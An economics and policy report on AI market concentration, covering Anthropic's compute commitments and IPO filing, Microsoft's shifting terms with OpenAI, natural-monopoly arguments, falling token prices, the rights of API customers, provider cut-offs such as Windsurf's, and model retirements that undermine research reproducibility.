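Merger law is poorly suited to partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs because it applies to changes in who controls a company. A lab can give an investor no board votes and still depend on it for the computers it needs next year.

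### Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders

The most detailed public account of such a partnership is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic amended the prospectus several times and raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic also published many of the underlying contracts but blacked out chip prices and the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

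The cloud companies have little formal say in how Anthropic is run. "Strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders have 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board.

Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more, which it can defer if Anthropic misses revenue targets. The contracts limit Google to 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon to 12%. Amazon has reached its limit, so $6.2 billion of its older loans to Anthropic have not converted into shares. According to Zinner, each investor can waive its own cap. The caps therefore do little to protect Anthropic from a larger shareholder, and the lack of voting rights protects it more.

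Anthropic depends on these companies much more as a customer. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner describe its largest supply agreements, as they stood in early November:

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
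| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can move work from Google's machines to Amazon's, and it has built software that assigns each job to the most suitable chips across its suppliers. But if its spending with Google then falls below the minimum, it still has to pay Google the difference. Switching therefore often makes no financial sense, unless Anthropic's needs grow so quickly that it exceeds all its minimums anyway.

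Anthropic has good reasons to accept such terms. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at significantly higher prices than under its long contracts. This spending and a $2 billion charge for matching donations helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A lab that refuses to commit keeps more freedom but pays more for computing power and may not get enough.

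Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and that what they learn about its business could help them compete with it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Companies have to list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that a supplier has done either.

### What the published totals count

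Newspapers and newsletters have given totals for Anthropic's commitments that differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because Anthropic left its own total blank in the October filing and readers added up the agreements themselves. Forlini did so for Fortune, as did Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Mowshowitz (2026) gave a rounder number in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gave a tally after the amendments.

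| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | The October minimums for the same three companies, plus the full SpaceX maximum |
| $441.7 billion | AIStockWire | Contracts that its tracker marks as non-cancellable |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases from the main suppliers, including smaller ones such as Nscale and Lambda |
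| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion for later capacity on Google's TPU chips |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Every signed contract on its tracker, with maximums counted in full |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The $475 billion plus deals to lease chips, and apparently the later TPU capacity |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rough figure for all compute commitments in the October filing |
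| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |

Anthropic raised its own total for compute commitments to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This is the best single figure for what Anthropic has signed for, but a poor guide to what it is obliged to pay, since some agreements allow it to leave early. The total also excludes the later TPU capacity, because the price depends on how much arrives and on other conditions. Adding the estimate for that capacity would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

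The official total does not fully show who the suppliers are. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which both sides had named. Akamai, a network and cloud company, has disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, roughly what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It can cover that year comfortably, because it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale. But the payments due by the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion, and the rest are spread over the years to 2045.

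Anthropic's own customers have committed to much less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans around a scenario near the bottom tenth of its forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. If that scenario proved too optimistic, the cloud companies would suffer too, because their contracts entitle them to payment but do not ensure that Anthropic will have the money.

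### Microsoft and OpenAI after exclusivity

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI received computing power at a fraction of the usual price. In return, it committed to spend billions of dollars on cloud services and promised Microsoft a share of its future revenue, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies.

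In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. But OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's technology and its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft could also effectively block OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company.

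Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. It received a stake of about 27% and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. In April 2026 the companies loosened the terms again. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments are capped and end in 2030.

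OpenAI has used this freedom to sign contracts with Oracle and Amazon. AIStockWire counts about $300 billion with Oracle, and its totals imply roughly $138 billion with Amazon. These figures are less certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI has no public filing of its own and has disclosed few cancellation terms.

Over seven years Microsoft has lost most of its say over where OpenAI runs and sells its models, but its share of OpenAI's profits has fallen much less and remains large. These changes concern two of the four meanings of democratisation, development and profits.

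### Dependants or partners

The AI Now Institute argues that the cloud companies benefit whatever happens to the labs. If computing power stays scarce, they control the supply. If models become more efficient, their costs fall and cheaper AI attracts more use, which also runs on their machines. As evidence, it cites the market's reaction in January 2025 to the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, which had released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors seemed to think that cheap models would help companies that already had products and customers.

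Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a similar loop. Labs train their models on the large companies' clouds, and the use of those models brings these companies revenue and data, which they can use to build better models and add computing power. On this view, a successful independent lab strengthens the platform companies because it relies on their other businesses to grow.

Anthropic's contracts support much of this. The company owes minimum payments to three competitors until 2033 or later and cannot easily escape them. Nearly half its revenue has come through cloud marketplaces that it does not control, and AWS withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026. The prices Anthropic paid for short-term compute also suggest that a lab without long contracts would be in a weak position.

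For any single supplier, the prospectus fits the other reading better. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so none of them can stop its work alone. The suppliers also need Anthropic. Sean calculates that its $110 billion commitment makes up about 19% of all the future business AWS has under contract. The AI Now Institute itself describes the partnerships as becoming less exclusive and more mutually dependent, though it thinks Microsoft kept its advantage where it mattered most, in selling AI to customers.

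Anthropic's use of SpaceX as a supplier is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Later deals bring this to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is slightly more than Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, spread evenly over each contract. But SpaceX also develops Grok, which makes it a direct competitor, as the investment-research firm PitchBook (2026) points out. Either company can use the 90-day exit, so from early 2027 SpaceX could take back one of Anthropic's largest supplies of computing power within three months.

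Anthropic's data centre plan, which it calls Anthropic Direct, would further reduce its dependence on competitors. Other companies will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them for $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. It expects this arrangement to make up a growing share of its spending on compute.

This kind of financing also creates obligations. Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would become about $1.09 billion after a year. Much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered for 2028 to 2031 will use Google's TPUs, even where another company supplies it.

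The evidence for mutual dependence is therefore strongest where a lab bargains with one cloud company at a time. There is much weaker evidence that labs can do without the platform companies as a group. The three clouds' minimums make up only about 31% of the $895.4 billion Anthropic had signed for by early November, which suggests that labs may come to depend on them less. Most of the rest goes to other landlords, chip suppliers and SpaceX, but a new lab without Anthropic's revenue or cash could not sign contracts on that scale with any of them.

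## How many frontier developers the market can support

If a frontier developer needs contracts as large as Anthropic's, the number of frontier developers depends on how many companies can earn enough to pay for them. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition behind the frontier. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model.

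Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revised version of the same study, described competition at the frontier as fierce. It kept the economic argument but now presented concentration as a future risk.

### Fixed costs and the size of the market

According to Korinek and Vipra, a developer pays a large sum once to pretrain a model, a smaller sum each time it adapts the model to a new area of work, and a small amount for each request. The pretraining cost does not grow with sales, so the average cost of an answer falls as the developer sells more of them. Economists call this an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because building one model that can check code, copyedit a report and plan a holiday costs less than having three companies each build a model for one of those jobs.

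The cost of developing each generation of models limits how many developers the market can support. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation costs a developer $5 billion in research and training. After paying for the computing power used to serve requests, the developer earns a margin of $2 per million tokens, the unit by which providers charge. It has to sell 2.5 quadrillion tokens to earn back the $5 billion. If customers buy 10 quadrillion tokens in total before the next generation arrives, the market can support at most four developers of equal size.

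The maximum number of equal firms the market can support is the margin per token times the total number of tokens sold, divided by each firm's fixed cost and rounded down.

| Illustrative case | Fixed cost per developer | Margin per million tokens | Break-even (quadrillion tokens) | Whole market (quadrillion tokens) | Most equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 billion | $2 | 2.5 | 10 | 4 |
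| Fixed cost triples, demand doubles | $15 billion | $2 | 7.5 | 20 | 2 |
| The same happens again | $45 billion | $2 | 22.5 | 40 | 1 |
| Fixed cost triples, demand quadruples | $15 billion | $2 | 7.5 | 40 | 5 |
| A price war halves the margin | $5 billion | $1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Korinek and Vipra worry mainly that fixed costs will grow faster than demand, as in the second and third rows. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems has roughly tripled every year, and they think this pressure helped push Inflection and Character.AI into their deals with Microsoft and Google. But better models also attract more customers, and Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

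Real firms differ in size, so the market usually supports fewer of them. At the starting point, if one developer sold 6 quadrillion tokens, the remaining 4 quadrillion would support only one more. The larger firm could also undercut the smaller one because it would spread the same $5 billion over more sales.

The price war in the last row is realistic too. In November 2024 the leading models were so similar that people comparing their answers would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Korinek and Vipra noted that prices seemed to barely cover the cost of running the models, as economists would expect when rivals sell near-identical products. Such prices leave developers little money to build their next model, so fierce competition can reduce the number of developers.

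Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the fixed cost matters only in relation to demand. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and serving ChatGPT's users costs around $5 billion, compared with more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On these figures, training costs are small relative to revenue, and several companies could afford them.

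But $1 billion is roughly the cost of training one model, excluding the experiments behind it. Subtracting $5 billion for inference from $13 billion of revenue leaves $8 billion, which would not cover the roughly $9 billion of research compute in Epoch AI's estimate for that year, let alone salaries. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money and attribute this mostly to investment in research and growth. They are probably right, but a lab that stopped investing would soon lose its place at the frontier, so research is effectively part of the fixed cost.

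Demand has since grown greatly. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $70 billion a year, more than five times the figure Goldstein and Salib used for OpenAI. But Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, partly because of its charge for donations. Revenue at one of the largest labs has therefore kept up with costs without moving far ahead of them.

### Prices and turnover since 2024

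The OECD's June 2026 brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, provides the best evidence that the market has room for more developers. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Over the past three years, the number of developers on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight, and models stayed there for only a few months.

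To find this frontier, the OECD scores each language model with a weighted average of its results on common benchmarks and looks up the price per token that customers pay through a cloud API. Each month, the frontier consists of the cheapest model at each level of quality, so a buyer who wants a better model than one of these has to pay more. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), who devised the method, found in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* that better and cheaper models replaced an average of 30% of those on the frontier every month.

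The price index uses the same kinds of data to separate changes in price from changes in quality. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens, and a year later a competitor sells an equally good model for $2. The price of that level of quality has fallen by 80%, even if the first developer now charges $10 for a newer, better model.

A fairly weak model can be on the OECD's frontier if nothing equally good costs less, so the eight developers may include makers of the best cheap models as well as makers of the most capable ones. The rise from two to eight is good evidence of competition across the whole price range, but it does not show that eight companies can afford to build the most capable models. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it, and notes that nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

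*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses purchase data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app makers access to hundreds of models and handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. It found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years. The OECD found a much smaller fall, probably because its index combines prices from across the market, while Demirer and colleagues followed the cheapest model at each level of ability.

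Although the price of a given quality of model collapsed, the average price that customers paid stayed fairly stable during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million tokens received. Customers were moving to better models instead of paying less for the old ones. The leading developers also tended to improve their models without cutting prices. Anthropic, for example, charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This helps explain why the collapse in prices did not destroy the leaders' revenue.

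The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year. The number of companies making models almost doubled, from 43 to 85, but nearly all the newcomers published their weights. The number of developers selling closed models had stayed at ten since April.

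OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Many are start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use, so they may change models more readily than a bank or a hospital would. Three of the study's four authors also work for Microsoft or Amazon, both of which sell AI models, though the study carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the companies' views.

### Why AI bills can rise while token prices fall

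An AI agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it works through many steps and processes what it reads and writes at each one. For example, a chatbot might use 2,000 tokens to answer a question, which would cost 2 cents at $10 per million tokens. After an 80% price cut, an agent that reads a company's files, writes a program and corrects its mistakes might use 200,000 tokens and cost 40 cents. That is 20 times as much, although the agent has also done much more work. The OECD therefore warns that falling token prices do not guarantee cheaper AI, especially for businesses that use it on a large scale.

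Heavy use by agents is expensive for customers but could help more developers survive, because it increases the total number of tokens sold. Price cuts alone would help less. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 1% price cut increased the number of tokens customers bought by just over 1%, which leaves revenue almost unchanged. Their estimate covers only the short run and compares companies selling the same model, so some of the extra sales may have been taken from competitors. To pay for rapidly rising fixed costs, the industry needs customers to find new uses for AI, not just to use more of it because it is cheap.

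### Who gets the money

Most of the 47 developers the OECD counted earn little from businesses. At the end of 2025, Anthropic received 40% of business spending on AI models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to Menlo Ventures figures cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). The venture capital firm is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a ranking that puts Anthropic first.

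Two years earlier, OpenAI's models had accounted for about 69% of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft, and Google for 7%, according to data cited by Korinek and Vipra. The two estimates probably define the market differently, so the exact changes mean little. But together the estimates suggest that OpenAI lost its dominance and that most of the money still went to a few companies. If Menlo's figures are even roughly right, falling prices and many new developers have spread the use of AI much more than its profits.

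### How last year's capability spreads

Falling costs have not removed the leaders' advantage, partly because they help the leaders too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this with a simple model. The price of hardware determines how many calculations a developer can buy, and the developer's algorithms determine how well an AI system built with those calculations performs. As chips and algorithms improve, each dollar buys more performance.

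Falling training costs mean that more people can afford to reach any given level of performance (the access effect). Training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Falling costs also let a developer with a fixed budget train a better model each year (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, an ordinary company and an individual who all want a model with some new ability. At first only the large developer can afford to train one. Later the company can, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large developer has a better model, so the three still rank in the same order.

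In practice, the gap between large developers and others may widen, because the large ones have increased their spending much faster and now keep many of their discoveries secret.

Goldstein and Salib put more weight on the access effect. They argue that developers of open-weight models can match the best model of six months ago for a fraction of its cost, which leaves a leader little time to charge monopoly prices. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, waiting six months saves only about 40% of the training cost, and a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would have to wait more than two years to match the leader's current model.

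If followers really catch up in six months on much smaller budgets, most of their savings must come from elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib point out that a slightly weaker model needs far less compute. Followers also save by learning from the leaders' experiments.

How much the remaining gap matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, after which larger budgets brought almost no improvement and smaller developers could catch up. In financial trading or a lawsuit, a slight advantage over an opponent can be worth a great deal. On OpenRouter, people used much weaker models for translation than for programming, and most use did not involve the most capable models. Dozens of developers can compete on simple tasks such as translating a menu, but the market for the hardest programming work may support only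 a few.

### When an oligopoly becomes entrenched

A market with three or four large firms can still be competitive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a few firms may dominate because they are more efficient, not because competition is weak. The number of firms matters less than whether a firm loses customers when it falls behind or charges too much, and whether a newcomer could win them. A market is contestable if newcomers can realistically do this.

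Some evidence suggests that newcomers can enter the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it released a model that ranked third in a comparison by Korinek and Vipra. They took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, though very few people can spend as much as Musk.

The evidence that customers switch developers is weaker. In any given month, more than half of the businesses in Demirer and colleagues' data used only one model, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. New models rarely take customers from other developers, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*. For example, most of the demand for a new Claude model from Anthropic does not come from people who were using Gemini. The technical lead can therefore change every few months while most existing customers stay with the same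 developer. OpenAI's large loss of market share may be due more to new customers choosing other developers than to existing ones leaving.

Low prices are not conclusive either. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* interprets current API pricing as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. Korinek and Vipra point out that many of today's platform companies came out of a similar period, when competitors lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors could charge more. They think AI differs in one important way, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins, whereas a social network is useless without other people.

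But AI also has a feedback loop that social networks lacked. A lab with a better model than its rivals can use it to develop the next one faster, and Korinek and Vipra warn that this could let the leader keep pulling further ahead. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that the loop has started. As long as several labs have similarly good models, the loop speeds them all up. It would entrench a single leader if that lab kept its best model to itself and its rivals could no longer catch up within a few months.

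## What an API customer can and cannot do

Most businesses that use AI will never build a frontier model, so the terms on which they can rent one matter most to them. For example, a five-person firm might sell town councils an assistant that uses a rented model to answer questions from their planning records. A clerk might ask it, "Has anyone applied to extend 12 Mill Lane before?"

### From question to answer

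The firm's software first searches the council's records and picks out three documents that mention the address. It combines them with the clerk's question and standing instructions, such as to answer only from the documents. It also lists tools the model may call, such as a search by date. Then it sends everything to the provider over the internet, along with a secret key that identifies the firm's account.

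When a firm sends a request, the provider checks its API key, makes sure it is within its rate limit (the amount of use allowed per minute) and may screen the text for banned uses. The model runs on the provider's chips and produces its reply token by token. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the provider may pass on only a summary of it, or none. If the answer requires another document, the model returns a search request instead. The firm's software runs the search and sends the result back in a second request. The provider then returns the answer and charges the firm for the tokens it sent and received.

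If the answers are poor, the firm can rewrite its instructions, improve its search or add examples. Some providers also offer fine-tuning. The firm uploads examples of good answers, and the provider trains an adapted version of the model, which stays on the provider's machines.

| Part of the service | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Instructions, documents, tools and, where offered, fine-tuning examples | Weights, training data, safety training and the kinds of fine-tuning allowed |
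| Information | Its own requests and the answers it receives | The model's internal workings and full reasoning |
| Cost and speed | Which model to use, and how often | Prices and rate limits |
| Versions | Often, the choice of a particular dated version | Updates and retirement dates |
| Access | Whether to leave | Whether to suspend the account |

### The case for keeping the weights

OpenAI launched its API in 2020 instead of releasing GPT-3, partly so that it could cut off people who misused the model. Shevlane (2022) generalised this argument in *Structured Access*. A model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order for anything dangerous.

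An API provider can watch for misuse, change the rules as it learns more, remove a capability that proves harmful, and fix a fault for all customers at once. If it publishes the weights instead, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Publishing only part of a system does not solve this problem. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive output, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not run the chatbot with the release alone, but those who found substitute code online could use it without restriction.

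Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access between complete secrecy and complete openness.

| Level | Example | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Read what the developer chooses to publish | Everything |
| Staged release | GPT-2 in 2019 | Use larger versions as they come out | Study misuse before releasing the next version |
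| Hosted | Midjourney's image generator | Enter requests and see the results | Monitor, restrict or withdraw use |
| API | GPT-3 | Build software on the model and sometimes fine-tune it | Monitor, restrict or withdraw use |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Run and modify the model, given enough computing power | Very little |
| Fully open | BLOOM | Also study the training data and code | Very little |

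Moving down the table makes research and outside scrutiny easier but misuse harder to control. A model can also become more open than its developer intended. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the service opened.

Shevlane accepts the objection that structured access gives the developer power over everyone else, but replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane doubts that publishing weights would spread power, because people who download a model gain no say over how anyone else uses it. Some uses also favour people who are already powerful. For example, an employee cannot use an AI surveillance system to monitor the boss, however easy it is to download.

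This is a good argument that someone should be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but a weaker one for leaving that decision to a company that sells the model and competes with some of its buyers. Shevlane concedes that only a wider system of governance would distribute the developer's power. Until governments build one, the developer decides what counts as misuse, mostly through its contracts.

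### What customers agree to

The main contract terms give the customer fairly generous rights over its own material. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the customer keeps its rights in what it sends and owns what the model returns. OpenAI promises not to use either to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. When the contract ends, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and abusive content. OpenAI would therefore not normally use the councils' planning records to train its next model.

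The same agreement gives the customer much less security about the service itself. New prices take effect 14 days after OpenAI posts them. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice, according to ConductAtlas, which publishes machine-written summaries of contracts. If an OpenAI update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days after the notice to terminate. OpenAI may suspend access, sometimes without warning, if the law requires it, if the customer breaks OpenAI's policies or if OpenAI needs to stop a security emergency.

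In most cases the customer cannot claim lost profits, and OpenAI's total liability is capped at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A firm that paid $5,000 in that period and lost $50,000 of business would recover at most $5,000. OpenAI does not promise that preview features will stay available, according to its *Service terms* (2026).

All three leading providers restrict competition, but to different degrees. Google and OpenAI forbid customers from using their services or output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid using Claude to "build a competing product or service" without its express approval, which could cover a customer who never trains a model. Brookings points out that Anthropic could apply the clause to any company whose coding, legal or financial app competes with one of its own. If Anthropic launched a planning-records assistant,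 the small firm could be in breach without having changed anything.

The bans on competing models mainly target distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer can then reproduce some of the results of expensive research for little more than the price of the API calls. Providers can make this harder by limiting requests, but they cannot easily tell a distiller from a busy customer.

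OpenAI's 2023 business terms barred customers from using its models' output to train competing models, with an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data (OpenAI, 2023). A records firm could therefore have used GPT's answers to train a small model that sorts planning applications by type, but not a general chatbot to compete with ChatGPT.

The best-known disputes involve Chinese developers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Providers understandably object to paying for research that competitors copy. But their complaint has drawn limited sympathy because they trained their own models on the work of millions of people, mostly without asking.

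### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a coding start-up. On 3 June, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice (now Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025). Brookings dates the cut-off to April, when the takeover talks became public, but reports from the time place it in June.

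After Anthropic cut its access to Claude, Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and had wanted to keep recommending Claude. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) noted that Windsurf was still independent, as far as was publicly known.

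Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) suggest another motive in *AI Neutrality*: Anthropic had its own coding tool, Claude Code, to sell. The shortage of computing power was real, but it probably doesn't explain the timing. Windsurf's paying users regained direct access to Claude on 16 July, two days after Cognition agreed to buy the company, when OpenAI was no longer a prospective owner.

In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. OpenAI told Wired that testing other companies' systems was standard industry practice, and pointed out that its own API was still open to Anthropic.

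In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI's access to Claude. xAI was not a direct customer, but its staff had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor, and Brookings says this was speeding up the development of xAI's own models. An xAI co-founder reportedly told staff that the loss would hurt productivity but push the company to build its own coding tools. Ramzanali and Rajan call the block an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper, because it targeted a customer's customer. Anthropic now depends on xAI's owner, SpaceX, for computing power.

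OpenAI and xAI are poor examples of vulnerable customers because both had frontier models of their own, and a company has an ordinary commercial reason not to help a direct competitor train one. Windsurf's case is more worrying for small firms because the company lost access over a takeover that had not happened.

Brookings nonetheless doubts that such cut-offs can do lasting damage while customers can switch to other suppliers. In early 2026 the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were about equally good at coding, and cheap open models from China, such as Zhipu's GLM-5, were not far behind. After its own cut-off, Windsurf discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 25% and still had some Claude capacity through other suppliers. It survived, though some users left for competitors.

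Being able to switch providers gives API customers real protection. But switching takes work, because instructions and tests that suit one model may not suit another, and most businesses use a single model for nearly everything. The three main providers are all moving into business applications, so a firm that competes with one may soon compete with all of them. Ramzanali and Rajan add that a provider could slow a competitor's service instead of ending it, which would be harder to detect. They propose a neutrality rule that would stop providers from unreasonably favouring some customers over others in similar positions.

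### Experiments on retired models

Scientists who use an API face a similar problem, even though they aren't competing with anyone. To check a published result, another researcher needs the same model, and the provider may have retired it. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in research on language processing. They used an AI model to identify every model mentioned in 74,029 papers published since 2018, checked a sample by hand, and compared the names with the providers' retirement records.

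Nearly half the papers published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of all the papers that used one, 71.6% used at least one version that the provider has since said it would retire, and 34.3% used at least one that it had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of these models gave an exact version, so researchers often could not be sure which version to rerun, even if the provider restored it. Most papers test several models, so losing one does not necessarily undermine the conclusions.

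Journals can take so long to publish a paper that the provider retires the model first. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 months after its release, and that a third of the 172 biomedical papers citing it came out after it was retired. Across the 50 most-used models, 42% of mentions were of a model that its provider had retired, or planned to retire, within two years of the paper's publication. OpenAI plans to retire the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, also after 16 months.

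One provider withdrew four of the eight model variants tested in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) a month after the researchers measured them, so the study can no longer be run as designed.

A provider can change the model behind a name that customers are still using. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that gave GPT models the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials, over 18 months. When OpenAI changed the model behind one name in November 2024, the results shifted sharply within a day. Customers can avoid such changes by requesting a dated version, but only until the provider retires it.

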